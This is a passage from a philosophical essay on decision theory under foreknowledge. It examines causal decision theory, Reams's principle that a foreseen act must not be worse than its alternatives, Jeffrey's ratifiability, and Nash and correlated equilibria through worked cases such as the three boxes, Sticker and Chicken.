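| Causal Independence | $100 | $100 | −$50 | −$50 |

If only the coin's chances count, CDT gives the agent the bad advice noted earlier, to take a bet she knows she will lose. Rabinowicz and Howard Sobel noticed that the matrix behind this advice violates Strong Centering, the principle that if the agent does a in world w, then w is what would result from her doing a. So in a world where she bets and the coin lands tails, betting loses her $50, and it makes no sense to say that she might have won.

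Strong Centering does not solve the problem alone. Since the agent knows that the coin will land tails, only the last two columns matter. If C(B) is her credence that she will bet, then

U(bet) = −50 × C(B) + 25 × (1 − C(B)) = 25 − 75 × C(B)

Betting is worse than declining if C(B) is more than one third, and better if it is less. If the oracle also tells her that she will decline, her credence that she will bet goes to 0 and betting is worth $25, so she has a reason to take the losing bet. If the oracle instead tells her that she will bet, betting is worth −$50, so she has a reason to decline. She could not foreknow either act, although it seems very easy to foresee that a sensible person who knows the coin will land tails will decline the bet. With Causal Independence, betting is worth −$50 whatever she expects to do, so an oracle can tell her that she will decline without giving her a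 reason to bet.

Gallow reports that Ned Hall, Christopher Meacham and Jack Spencer suggest changing the chances instead, so that the coin's chance of landing tails is more than 50 per cent if the oracle's report counts as knowledge. This also gives the right advice, but foreseeing how a coin will land does not make it less fair. Gallow prefers to leave the chance at 50 per cent and appeals to an observation by Sidney Morgenbesser. If someone refuses a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads, people are sure that she would have won, rather than had an even chance of winning, if she had taken the bet.

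Strong Centering is still needed when chancy events do depend on the choice. Suppose that nobody will toss the coin unless the agent bets. How it lands then depends on what she does, so Causal Independence is silent. If the oracle tells her that she will bet and lose, Strong Centering makes betting worth −$50, which is less than declining. Without it, she could still value the bet at $25 by the coin's chances and go ahead. In general, if she is certain that she will do a, Strong Centering reduces the formula to

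U(a) = Σ_w C(w) · D(w)

The foreseen act is worth what the oracle has led the agent to expect from it, and imaging is needed only for the acts she is certain not to perform. Gallow defends Strong Centering mainly with a case in which the agent chooses which of two biased coins to flip. Lewis rejected Strong Centering, and recognised that accepting it would mean giving up his formula in terms of causal hypotheses. Gallow finds no clear reason for the rejection in Lewis's writings.

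Gallow combines the two principles in a single procedure, stated in terms of causal models. If the agent already performs the act in a world, the procedure leaves that world unchanged. If she does not, it changes the act, keeps everything the act does not influence, and uses the model's probabilities to determine the rest.

An agent cannot always follow the recipe of holding fixed everything she cannot influence. Fusco discusses an argument by Adam Elga about deterministic laws of nature. Suppose that the laws and some fact about the remote past together entail that a woman will raise her hand. She has no influence over the past, and apparently none over the laws. But if she supposes that she keeps her hand down, she cannot hold both fixed, because together they contradict the supposition. An oracle does not create this difficulty by itself, because she does not have to hold fixed a report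 that depends on her act.

### Conditioning before or after imaging

In Gallow's version of CDT, the agent updates on the evidence before supposing the act. He shows that the order can matter with a case called Sticker. On Christmas Eve there are two gifts under the tree, one for a girl and one for her sister. One contains the year's most popular toy and the other a lump of coal, and the girl does not know which. She has a sticker to put on one of the gifts, but it has no effect on who gets what. An oracle tells her that the gift she puts it on contains the toy.

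Suppose the toy is worth 1 to her and the coal 0. Before the report, she gives each of the four combinations a credence of ¼. Under the rule Hitchcock proposes in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016), she should start from these earlier credences, image them on the act, and only then condition on the report. The table compares the two orders for the act of putting the sticker on her own gift.

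| | Gets toy, sticker on own | Gets toy, sticker on sister's | Gets coal, sticker on own | Gets coal, sticker on sister's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |
| CDT: condition on the report | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| CDT: then image on the act | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Hitchcock: image on the act | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Hitchcock: then condition on the report | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under CDT, putting the sticker on her own gift and putting it on her sister's are each worth ½, so she has no reason to prefer either. Under Hitchcock's rule, the values are 1 and 0, so she must put it on her own. If her evidence concerned only things that her act does not influence, the order would make no difference, because imaging would leave the probability of that evidence unchanged. But the report is about whether the gift with the sticker contains the toy, which depends partly on where she puts the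 sticker.

Such a report also creates a new correlation, because she can now infer the toy's exact location from the sticker's position, which previously gave her no evidence about the toy. Models of causation normally treat an intervention as uninformative about anything it does not affect, but Stern's *The Chances of Choices* points out that the axiom behind this does not guarantee it for an agent who has evidence about the effects of her own choice.

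Gallow argues against Hitchcock's verdict by asking how the choice looks to someone who can see inside the gifts. Suppose the sister is choosing, the toy is worth $100 to her, and she must pay $90 to put the sticker on her own gift. Whatever the onlooker sees, the payment looks like a waste, because the sister will get the same thing if she keeps her money. This will not persuade an evidentialist, who will point out that girls who put the sticker on their own gifts get the toy. But anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem has already rejected that argument, and should reject it here.

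Hitchcock's rule faces a further difficulty if the oracle also reports the act. Suppose it adds that the girl will put the sticker on her own gift. Under CDT, she is now certain of getting the toy, and she would get it wherever she put the sticker. Both acts are worth 1, so the foreseen act meets the weak requirement but not the strict one. To value the deviation under Hitchcock's rule, she first images on putting the sticker on her sister's gift, which leaves no credence in worlds where it is on her own. She then has to condition on the report that it is on her own, which requires dividing by zero, the problem that imaging had solved for CDT.

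In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* (2021), Stern proposes another rule for agents with evidence about the outcomes of their choices. The agent conditions on her ordinary evidence, then supposes that she performs the act while her foreknowledge remains true. Suppose an agent can take $1 or $100, but not both, and an oracle says that she will take the $100. To value taking the $1, she has to suppose both that she takes only the $1 and that she takes only the $100. Gallow objects that nobody knows what would happen in such a case, so the rule gives no value to taking the $1, and the agent cannot use it even to conclude that taking the $100 is better.

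He considers a repair in which she first supposes that her foreknowledge is true, whatever its causes, and then supposes that she takes the $1. The result depends on what counts as foreknowledge. If only the oracle's words count, the second supposition cancels the first and taking the $1 is worth $1, as it should be. But she can also infer from the oracle's report that she will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If that counts too, supposing that she takes the $1 does not cancel it. She would take the $1 and still somehow be $100 richer, so the two acts are equally good. Defining foreknowledge narrowly does not prevent this, since the oracle might have told her only that she would be $100 richer.

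The same repair would also create the opposite problem, because keeping foreseen outcomes fixed makes it far too easy for an act to pass. If the oracle said that she would take the $1 and end up only $1 richer, and she kept both parts of the prediction fixed, taking the $100 would also leave her $1 richer. Taking the $1 would then satisfy the weak requirement, even though she could have taken $100. Stern designed the rule for cases in which an agent foresees an effect of her choice, such as the result of a medical test, and Gallow acknowledges that foreknowledge of the choice itself was not his subject.

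### Price's view of causation

All of these proposals take the causal facts for granted and disagree about how to reason from them. Price thinks that cases of foreknowledge should change what people count as a cause. He considers an agent who can bet on a fair coin for free. A winning bet pays $100 on heads and $50 on tails. A source with a crystal ball tells her that the coin lands tails on 99 per cent of the occasions when she bets. Heads has the higher expected payoff if she goes by the coin's chances ($50 against $25), but tails does if she goes by the evidence ($49.50 against $1).

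Lewis thought it obvious that someone with a crystal ball should trust it over the chances, so he would seem to favour tails. But if the agent may also decline to bet, the crystal ball tells her only how the coin lands if she bets, and Lewis's theory does not let her use credences that are conditional on her own acts. Price concludes that the theory recommends heads. He finds it implausible that being able to refuse free money should reverse the choice between the two bets. The conflict is less sharp than he suggests if the agent already knows that she will bet, because her unconditional credence in tails is then 0.99, and a causalist who holds the result of the toss fixed can also recommend tails.

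Price would remove the conflict by defining causation in terms of evidence. On his proposal, B causally depends on A if and only if an expert agent, working out the news value of bringing about A, would take P(B | A) to differ from P(B). By this definition, the girl with the sticker can cause her gift to contain the toy, even though Santa packed the gift earlier. CDT would then recommend the same acts as EDT, without any change to its decision rule.

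The usual objection is that, in ordinary cases, an act can clearly be evidence of something it does not cause. Suppose that a gene makes people more likely to smoke and also more likely to get cancer. Smoking is then evidence of the gene, but nobody can get rid of a gene by not smoking. Price agrees, but replies that someone who understands how the gene works would be mistaken to treat her own decision about smoking as evidence about whether she has it. This reply is more convincing for the gene than for the sticker. The girl has been told that the gift with the sticker contains the toy, so learning more about her own motives will not remove the connection between them. Either she can affect what Santa did, or she has evidence about something she cannot affect, and the second description fits everything else she believes about stickers.

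Price's definition also depends on P(B | A), which the ratio formula leaves undefined when act A has probability 0. He wants the probabilities to come from the agent's own point of view while she deliberates. He also accepts that deliberation crowds out prediction, so she would not be certain of her act while still choosing. His account can therefore handle an agent who foresees how a coin will land, but it gives the woman with the boxes no value for box 2 unless she first stops believing that she will open box 1.

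## Why deviating from the foreseen act must not pay

Once the oracle has told the woman that she will open box 1 and find it empty, each of the other boxes looks $50 better to her. Reams concluded that no oracle could truthfully have told her this. His derivation leaves several premises unstated, and those premises support the weak requirement but not the strict one.

### The derivation

Call the foreseen act a*. The argument needs five premises:

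1. The foreknowledge is true, so the agent performs a*.
2. She still has the foreknowledge when she chooses, so her credences at that moment take account of it.
3. She chooses an act that maximizes expected utility by those credences.
4. The deviations are available to her.
5. Nothing interferes between choice and act, so she performs whatever act she chooses.

She performs a*, and nothing interferes, so a* is the act she chose. She chooses only acts that maximize expected utility, so nothing available to her has a higher expected utility than a*. Every deviation b is available to her. Therefore, for every b,

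U(b) ≤ U(a*)

where U is calculated from the credences she has after the report. This is the weak requirement.

Without the premise that she still has the foreknowledge, the conclusion would be almost trivial, because anyone who follows CDT does what is best by her own credences, whether or not an oracle has spoken to her. Before the report, the woman gives each box one chance in three of holding the money, so each is worth $33.33, and she may well open box 1 and find it empty. She could also do so after the report if she had forgotten it or if the oracle had left it in a sealed envelope. But if she follows CDT, she cannot open box 1 while she is certain that it is empty and thinks that another box might not be.

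Reams expresses the foreknowledge as P(a* > o*) = 1, where o* is the foreseen outcome and a* > o* means that o* would result if the agent did a*. This does not imply that she does a*. A woman who has peeked into box 1 and seen nothing there is certain that she would find it empty if she opened it, and for that reason she will open a different box. The argument therefore needs a separate premise that the agent performs a*, and her own certainty of this is a further condition, C(a*) = 1. Conversely, if she is certain that she will do a* and get o*, Strong Centering guarantees that P(a* > o*) = 1.

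Reams then points out that deviating would contradict the assumption that the agent correctly foresaw her act. But this shows only that she does not deviate. To conclude anything about how she values the alternatives, we also have to assume that she does what she values most, which a weak-willed agent might not do.

The deviations must also be available. If boxes 2 and 3 were locked, the oracle could truthfully tell the woman that she would open box 1 and find it empty, even if she would rather try the others. Certainty about an act does not make the alternatives unavailable, as a lock does. Suppose an agent who may take either $1 or $100 hears from the oracle that she will take the $1, and takes it. Gallow says that she could instead have begun to deliberate, seriously considered taking the $100, and formed the intention to take it. As she watched herself carry out this intention, she would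 have become less and less confident in the report. She would then have taken the $100, and so would never have known that she would take the $1.

In Gallow's description, the agent who goes for the $100 is no longer certain of the report by the time she acts. The report is also false in this case, because she takes the $100, so her loss of certainty is not a way around the argument, which assumes that she has foreknowledge when she chooses. For a report to be both true and believed when she chooses, her confidence in it must survive her deliberation, which is unlikely if she can see that she would do better by making it false.

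The premise that nothing interferes is needed because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a decision may fail to produce the act it selects. If the woman will decide on box 2 but stumble and knock box 1 open, an oracle could foresee this and tell her that she will open box 1, even though she prefers box 2. She must also expect that nothing will interfere, because an agent who doubts that she can carry out her decisions should compare the decisions rather than the acts. In the Encyclopedia's example, a driver would save time by driving through a flooded stretch of road, but deciding to do so may be a bad idea because the water may be deep enough to swamp the car. An oracle could then tell the driver that she will take the long way round, even if getting through the water would be better.

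### Ties

The premises do not support Reams's strict requirement, because an act that maximizes expected utility need only be at least as good as every alternative. If two acts tie for best, CDT permits either, and performing either is consistent with the premises.

A case that Gallow calls No Difference shows what the strict requirement would wrongly exclude. An agent must take either the box on the left, Lefty, or the box on the right, Righty. Yesterday, somebody predicted which she would take and put the same amount in both boxes: $100 each if the prediction was Lefty, and $10 each if it was Righty. She is certain that the prediction was correct. The two boxes therefore have the same expected utility for her, whatever she thinks she will do:

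U(Lefty) = U(Righty) = 100 × C(Lefty) + 10 × C(Righty)

If an oracle tells her that she will take Lefty, she becomes certain that each box contains $100. If it tells her that she will take Righty, she becomes certain that each contains $10. Since the boxes are equal in value either way, she has no reason to make the report false, and each act meets the weak requirement but not the strict one. Anyone who accepts the strict requirement must say that she can't foreknow which box she will take, even though she will take one and the news would give her no motive to switch.

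Adding a rule for ties could yield the strict requirement, but most such rules would not. Suppose the agent always takes the leftmost of several equally good options. Then she will take Lefty, and an oracle can tell her so, even though Righty is just as good. The strict requirement follows only if she never performs a foreseen act when another act is equally good. Such an agent would take Righty on hearing "Lefty" and Lefty on hearing "Righty". CDT permits this behavior but does not require it, and Reams gives no reason to think she would behave this way.

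The prediction could instead come from a forecaster who knows only the agent's options, her preferences and the credences she will have after hearing the forecast, and who works out from these what a maximizer of expected utility would do. If two acts tie for best, the forecaster cannot tell which she will perform, so a forecast derived this way must name an act that is better than every other, as the strict requirement says. An oracle can report that she takes Lefty even when her preferences do not settle the matter, because its report is an effect of the act itself. Since Reams's principle is about foreknowledge, he seems entitled only to the weak requirement.

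The difference matters in practice because a tie is easily broken. If taking Lefty cost one cent, Righty would be better by a cent whatever the oracle said, and the oracle could no longer truthfully tell her that she would take Lefty.

### Adding a bomb

In Reams's first scenario, which has no bomb, the woman deviates if the oracle says she will find box 1 empty. If it says she will find the money there, box 1 is worth $100 to her and the others nothing, so the foreseen act meets even the strict requirement. Finding the money is therefore the only outcome she can foreknow, and she can foreknow it only if there is money in one of the boxes.

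His second scenario replaces one of the empty boxes with a box that contains a bomb. The oracle again tells the woman that she will open box 1 and find it empty. She can infer that one of the other boxes holds the money and the other holds the bomb, but not which is which. If setting off the bomb is as bad for her as losing L dollars, then

U(open box 2) = U(open box 3) = ½ × 100 + ½ × (−L) = (100 − L)/2

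The foreseen act is better than either of these only if L is more than 100.

| Cost of the bomb | Value of box 1 | Value of box 2 or 3 | Requirement that opening box 1 meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0 | $40 | Neither |
| $100 | $0 | $0 | Weak only |
| $1,000 | $0 | −$450 | Weak and strict |

Reams describes the bomb as a catastrophic loss, so his scenario belongs in the bottom row. A bomb that did only $20 of damage would not keep her from trying another box.

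The bottom row also assumes that she has to open one of the boxes. Reams doesn't mention the option of leaving them all shut, though it would be obvious to somebody who knew there was a bomb in the room. If she has that option, it is also worth $0, so it ties with opening a box she knows to be empty, and opening box 1 meets only the weak requirement. If lifting the lid takes any effort, leaving the boxes shut is better, and she cannot foreknow that she will open box 1.

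Reams says that his principle does not imply that the foreseen act is "globally optimal". He is right if acts are judged by their actual results, since the woman would have been $100 better off opening box 2 if the money is there. But by her credences after the report, no available act is better than opening box 1. The word "satisfying" in the principle's name is therefore a little misleading, because it suggests an act that is merely good enough.

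In *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, Hare and Hedden (2015) explain this standard with the example of a guest who is offered hors d'oeuvres. She is hungry and wants to please her host, and she does not know that the food carries a lethal strain of botulism. Philosophers say that she "subjectively ought" to eat it, because what a person subjectively ought to do depends on what she believes about the world. In the same sense, the woman choosing between the boxes ought to open box 1 even if the money is in box 2.

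The relevant beliefs are those she holds after the report. In Gallow's Foreknown Loss, for example, the agent can foreknow that she will decline the bet, although declining would have been a mistake if she had not heard how the coin would land.

### Two senses of "self-fulfilling"

Reams also describes the foreseen act as "rationally self-fulfilling". "Self-fulfilling" usually has a causal sense. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, describe a self-fulfilling prophecy as, roughly, a prediction that brings about its own truth. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term in 1948 for a false view of a situation that leads people to act in a way that makes it true.

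King and Mertens's main example is an experiment that Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson published in 1968. The children at an elementary school took an intelligence test that the researchers presented as a test for intellectual "blooming". The researchers then picked about 20 per cent of the children at random and told their teachers that these children would make remarkable gains over the next eight months. Nothing about the children themselves supported this prediction. When the children took the same test again, the chosen ones had gained significantly more than the rest. The researchers explained this by saying that the teachers had treated them differently, though King and Mertens note a later review that warned against overstating such effects.

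An oracle's report may influence the act it describes, but Reams's argument does not require this. Suppose the oracle tells an agent that she will take $100 rather than $1. Taking the $100 easily meets the strict requirement, and she would have taken it without being told. Her belief is true, but it did not cause her to take the money. The argument establishes that her belief gives her no reason to falsify it. If the foreseen act is tied with another, as Lefty is with Righty, the belief gives her no reason to make it true either.

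A report can also cause an act that fails the requirement. Hearing that she will open an empty box might make the woman so nervous that she fumbles and opens box 1 after deciding on box 2. The report would then be self-fulfilling in the causal sense, even though she still thought box 2 was the better choice. The argument does not apply to her, because her nervousness kept her from acting on her choice.

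The bomb scenario may involve both senses. The three boxes were equally bad bets before the report, but box 1 is better than the others after it, so the woman may open box 1 because of what she heard. On one popular definition, a prediction is "reflexive" if the way someone disseminates it is a causal factor in whether it comes true. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, finds this too broad. Suppose a scholar predicts how many papers will appear in a group of journals, and the number is right only because the paper containing his prediction appears in one of them. His paper makes the prediction true, although nobody reacted to what it said. Harel thinks the relevant influence is how agents react to believing a prediction.

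Harel is writing about predictions that scientists deduce from theories, but the distinction is useful here too. If the woman opens box 1 because she believes the report, she is reacting in Harel's sense. Her reason comes from the part of the report about the box's contents. She would have had the same reason if the oracle had said only that box 1 was empty.

### When the news is uncertain

Reams asked whether his principle could be extended to foreknowledge that is less than certain. Most of the derivation carries over, because it doesn't depend on the agent's credence in a* being exactly 1. If she performs a*, no deviation can be better than a* by the credences she has when she chooses, whatever they are. It is harder to say how confident she can become in the news before she has a reason to deviate.

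In the first scenario, let q be the woman's credence that box 1 is empty, and suppose she thinks that boxes 2 and 3 are equally likely to hold the money. Then

U(open box 1) = 100 × (1 − q)

U(open box 2) = U(open box 3) = 100 × q/2 = 50q

Another box is better when 50q > 100 − 100q, that is, when q > 2/3. Before she heard the report, her credence that box 1 was empty was already 2/3, so even the slightest trust in the report is enough to make her deviate. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the report comes from a real oracle, and that otherwise it is uninformative. Then q is 0.01 + 0.99 × 2/3 = 0.67, so box 1 is worth $33 and each of the others is worth $33.50.

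The threshold is so low because the boxes were initially tied. If box 1 is close at hand and reaching either of the others takes $5 worth of effort, she deviates only when q is greater than 0.7, which means she must think there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the source is an oracle. If she trusted a real oracle less than that, it could tell her that she would open box 1 and find it empty, and she would then do so.

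The threshold also depends on how she divides her credence between the other two boxes. If her credences that the money is in boxes 1, 2 and 3 are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, then q is only 0.6, but box 2 is worth $50 and box 1 $40. However she divides it, box 1 is best if q is less than ½, and one of the others is better if q is more than 2/3.

With the bomb, evidence that box 1 is empty makes opening it more attractive. Suppose the bomb costs $1,000 and box 1, if not empty, is equally likely to hold the money or the bomb. If q is ½, opening box 1 is worth −$225 and opening either of the others is worth −$337.50. Box 1 is better than the others whenever q is greater than 1/3, which was her credence before the news. But if she may leave all the boxes shut, she should do so as long as she has any doubt. If she is 99 per cent sure that box 1 is empty, for example, opening it is still worth −$4.50. Opening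 box 1 and leaving the boxes shut are tied only when she is certain, whereas Lefty and Righty remain tied however unsure she is.

An agent can also infer, with some uncertainty, what she will do from news about an outcome. Gallow borrows Stern's case of a woman who would enjoy smoking but would hate to get lung cancer, which smoking causes by blackening the lungs. An oracle tells her that a future medical test will find her lungs blackened. In Gallow's version, she is very confident that only smoking blackens lungs, so she is also very confident that she will smoke. Stern thinks she might as well enjoy the cigarette, because her lungs will blacken whatever she does. Gallow replies that the woman knows only that her lungs will blacken, and that if she does not smoke they will probably stay clear.

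In reply, Gallow accepts the derivation. Not smoking is the better act for her, even though she is nearly certain that she will smoke. If she follows CDT, she will not smoke, and the oracle's report can be true only if something else blackens her lungs. If she is right that nothing else will, the oracle could not truthfully have made that report.

In the box scenarios, it makes no difference how sure the woman is that she will open box 1, since her choice is no evidence about where the money is. In other cases an agent's confidence about his own act can change which act is best. Gallow, in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, describes a man called Casey who must choose between two envelopes, c and d. His fairy godmother has predicted his choice, and he is certain that she predicted correctly. If she predicted c, she put $1 in c and nothing in d. If she predicted d, she put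 a larger sum in d and nothing in c. Let the larger sum be $100, and suppose that Casey is 99 per cent sure that he will take c. Then

U(c) = 0.99 × $1 = $0.99

U(d) = 0.01 × $100 = $1

Under CDT, he should take d. If he were certain that he would take c, then c would be worth $1 and d would be worth nothing, so taking c would meet the strict requirement. With these sums, c is the better choice only if he is more than 100/101 (about 99.01 per cent) sure that he will take it. In Gallow's general version, the larger sum is $1 divided by Casey's doubt about taking c. So for any nonzero doubt, there is a version of the case in which he should take d.

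Gallow thinks that Casey can know that he will take c even though he is slightly unsure, provided that his evidence is good enough and he does take c. But a small chance of error can matter when the stakes are high, which is why people sensibly buy insurance that they know they will not need. If the news leaves Casey with a doubt of 1 per cent and he follows CDT, he takes d, so he did not know that he would take c. He can foreknow taking c if the news makes him certain of it. Reams's principle is therefore safest as a claim about agents who are certain of what they will do. For anyone less certain, whether an act is foreseeable depends on how much doubt remains and what is at stake if the doubt is justified.

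## Ratifiable acts and equilibrium in games

Long before Reams wrote his post, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a similar test for agents who have no oracle. Jeffrey had developed EDT in *The Logic of Decision*, and in the second edition (1983) he tried to make the theory recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He suggested that an agent should choose an act that she would still think best once she had decided on it. He called such a decision ratifiable. To apply the test, she imagines that she has decided, works out what her decision would be evidence for, and checks whether she would then rather do something else.

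### Deciding and doing

Let D_a mean that the agent finally decides to do a. For an evidentialist, the value of doing b after deciding on a is

V(b | D_a) = Σ_K C(K | D_a and b) · u(b, K)

The decision to do a is ratifiable if V(a | D_a) is at least as great as V(b | D_a) for every available act b.

Jeffrey conditioned on the decision because conditioning on the act itself would make the comparison impossible. The agent would have to suppose that she does both a and b, which has probability zero. But she can decide on a and still do b, because her hand slips or someone interrupts her. As long as she assigns such slips a positive probability, the formula gives every alternative a value.

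In Newcomb's problem, suppose the prediction is 99 per cent accurate about the agent's final decision, and that once her decision is known, her act gives no further evidence about the prediction. If she decides to take one box, her credence that the million is there is 0.99 whichever act she performs. Taking one box is then worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000, so the decision is not ratifiable. If she decides to take both, her credence that the million is there is 0.01. Taking one box is then worth $10,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, so taking both is the only ratifiable decision.

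This result depends on what the predictor can predict. If it also anticipated slips and was 99 per cent accurate about which boxes she actually took, her act would remain evidence about the million even after she had decided. Taking one box would again have an expected value of $990,000, against $11,000 for taking both, and it would pass Jeffrey's test.

The causal version of the test avoids this problem by letting the decision count as evidence but not the act. An act a is ratifiable in this sense if, for every b,

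Σ_K C(K | D_a) · u(a, K) ≥ Σ_K C(K | D_a) · u(b, K)

The weights are the same on both sides, and the agent can value b even if she is certain she will not slip. Skyrms (1990) thinks one form of Jeffrey's doctrine is clearly correct, because pursuing a ratifiable act cannot lead to an act not worth choosing. He finds it much more doubtful that causal and evidential decision theory must agree at the moment of action. The example of the predictor who anticipates slips shows how the two theories could disagree even then.

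The causal inequality is very close to the weak requirement. Suppose an oracle tells the agent only that she will do a. If she is sure that she does whatever she decides, she learns from the report what she would learn from deciding on a. If the report is not evidence about anything else, her credences afterwards are C(K | D_a), and she can foreknow a if and only if a is ratifiable. Some decisions have no ratifiable act, and in those cases an oracle could not tell her what she will do.

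### When the report includes the outcome

The oracle in *The Principle of Satisfying Foreknowledge* tells an agent the outcome of her act as well as the act itself, so it reveals more than her decision does. In the three-box case, the woman's decision to open box 1 gives her no evidence about where the money is, so the boxes remain tied and opening box 1 is ratifiable. An oracle could tell her that she will open box 1, but it could not truthfully add that she will find it empty, because she would then prefer to open another.

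The requirement therefore applies to an act and an outcome together. To see how this relates to ratifiability, we can sort the possible results of an act by what an oracle might say about them. Let o be a possible outcome of doing a, and let G(o) be the amount by which a would be better than b if the agent knew that she would do a and get o. Then a's advantage over b, when she knows only that she has decided on a, is the average

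Σ_o C(o | D_a) · G(o)

If she finds the money in box 1, that box is better than box 2 by $100. If she finds box 1 empty, it is worse than box 2 by $50. The average is

⅓ × 100 + ⅔ × (−50) = 0

so the two boxes tie. It follows that if an agent could foreknow an act together with any of the outcomes it might have, the act must be ratifiable. But a ratifiable act may have some outcomes that she could not foreknow.

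An act can also be unratifiable even though the agent could foreknow both the act and a good outcome. In Reams's bomb scenario, if the bomb costs $1,000 and the woman may leave the boxes shut, opening box 1 has an expected value of (100 + 0 − 1,000)/3 = −$300 before any report, so it is not ratifiable. But if the oracle tells her that she will open it and find the money, she has good reason to open it. Checking whether an act is ratifiable therefore does not cover everything an oracle could report about it.

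### Nash's argument about rational prediction

In a game, an agent also needs to know what other people will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a Prisoner's Dilemma between two psychological twins, each of whom knows that the other thinks as he does. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 6 and the other gets 0. If an oracle tells a twin that he will cooperate, he infers that his twin will too, so defecting would raise his payoff from 2 to 6. If the oracle tells him that he will defect, he infers that his twin will defect, so cooperating would lower his payoff from 1 to 0. He can therefore foreknow only that he will defect, though both twins would prefer that they both cooperate.

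John Nash applied similar reasoning to all the players of a game at once. In his doctoral thesis, *Non-Cooperative Games* (1950), he asked what a rational prediction would be for a game played only once. He thought that the players should be able to work out the prediction and use it, and that knowing what to expect of the others should not lead any player "to act out of conformity with the prediction". The economist Eric van Damme put the point more strongly at a Nobel seminar (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994, *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*). He said that a theory of rational behavior is "self-destroying" if it prescribes anything that fails this test.

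Let the prediction be a list of strategies s* = (s₁*, ..., sₙ*), with one for each player, and let p_i be player i's payoff. Player i knows the prediction and believes that the others will act as it says. If he maximizes his payoff and still does what the prediction says he will, no other strategy t_i can be better for him against theirs:

p_i(s*) ≥ p_i(s₁*, ..., t_i, ..., sₙ*)

A list of strategies that satisfies this condition for every player is what Nash called an equilibrium point and economists now call a Nash equilibrium.

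The argument has the same form as the derivation of the weak requirement, but it relies on the player's knowledge of what everyone else will do. Given that knowledge, learning what he himself will do tells him nothing more about his payoffs. In the twins' case, by contrast, a player's own act was his only evidence about the other player's act.

The game of Chicken shows a limit of Nash's argument. Ann and Ben drive toward each other, and each can swerve (yield) or drive on (dare). Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

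| | Ben yields | Ben dares |
|---|---|---|
| Ann yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Ann dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two equilibria, one driver yields and the other dares. In a third, each yields with probability 2/3. Yielding is then worth ⅔ × 6 + ⅓ × 2 = 4⅔ to Ann, and daring is worth ⅔ × 7 = 4⅔, so she has no reason to prefer either. Because of this tie, the third equilibrium would fail the strict requirement, but Nash's inequality and the weak requirement both allow ties.

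Nash also wanted a rational prediction to be unique. In his terms, a game is solvable if the players always end up in an equilibrium, even when each takes their part from a different one. Chicken fails this condition, because Ann dares in one equilibrium and Ben dares in another, and if both dare they both get 0. The drivers therefore cannot use Nash's argument to work out what to expect. He allowed that there might be good but rough reasons for favoring some equilibria over others, and reported that tests of one unsolvable game showed a tendency toward one of its equilibria. An oracle does not need such reasons, because if Ann is going to yield while Ben dares, it can tell them both so.

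Van Damme names two further assumptions behind the argument, that players actively randomize and that they know both the game and its solution. John Harsanyi showed how to do without the first. On his interpretation, the 2/3 in Chicken can be Ben's credence that Ann will yield, even though Ann chooses without randomizing. The assumption about knowledge is harder to give up. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, notes that one player has a reason to play his part in an equilibrium only if he expects the other to play hers, and that this expectation depends on what she expects of him. He thinks the reasoning is consistent but "hardly compelling". It would make sense if each player knew for some specified reason what the others were doing, but he considers this too much to assume.

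### Correlated equilibrium

Aumann's own notion of equilibrium requires less, since each player needs to know only his own act. For example, a mediator might pick a combination of acts at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and privately suggest to each player his part in it. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from his suggested act when the others follow theirs.

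Suppose the mediator in Chicken never tells both drivers to dare, and picks each of the other three cells with probability 1/3. If he tells Ann to yield, she can infer that he is equally likely to have told Ben to yield or to dare. Her expected payoffs are

Yield: ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 4

Dare: ½ × 7 + ½ × 0 = 3.5

so she should yield. If the mediator tells her to dare, she knows that he told Ben to yield, and daring gets her 7 rather than 6. The same holds for Ben, and each driver expects (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 before the mediator speaks. No Nash equilibrium gives both of them that much, and they could not reach it by tossing a coin everyone can see to choose among the Nash equilibria.

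The general condition is easy to state for two players. Let p_jk be the probability that the mediator tells the first player to do j and the second to do k, and let h_jk be the first player's payoff if they do so. For every suggestion j and every alternative q, the first player needs

Σ_k p_jk · (h_jk − h_qk) ≥ 0

and a matching condition applies to the second player. This is the obedience inequality. It follows from comparing the player's expected payoffs after he hears j. His credence that the other player has heard k is then p_jk divided by the total probability of j. He uses the same credences to value both j and q because, as Aumann puts it, deviating changes his payoffs but not his information. Multiplying both sides by the total probability of j gives the inequality.

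If the first player's causal hypotheses are the other player's possible acts, and his decisions and acts follow the mediator's probabilities, his credences after hearing j are the credences C(K | D_j) he would have on deciding to do j. The obedience inequality is then the causal test of ratifiability multiplied by a positive number. So a set of probabilities is a correlated equilibrium exactly when each act that might occur is ratifiable for the player who would perform it. If the players' acts are also independent, so that neither is evidence about the other, the equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

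This comparison requires beliefs about acts that a player does not perform. Shin (1991), in *A reconstruction of Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability in terms of counterfactual beliefs*, treats Jeffrey's notion in terms of such beliefs. When Ann knows that she will yield, she needs an opinion about what Ben would do if she dared. In the mediator's scheme, she assumes that his choice would be the same, because her daring could not change what the mediator has already told him.

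The obedience inequality also limits how often the mediator can suggest that both drivers yield, which is the best outcome for them together. Ann will yield only if her credence that Ben will yield is at most 2/3, since above that daring is better for her. If the mediator never suggests that both dare, and makes the two cells in which only one driver yields equally likely, he can suggest that both yield with a probability of up to ½. At that limit, each driver's expected payoff is 5.25, and a driver told to yield is indifferent between obeying and daring.

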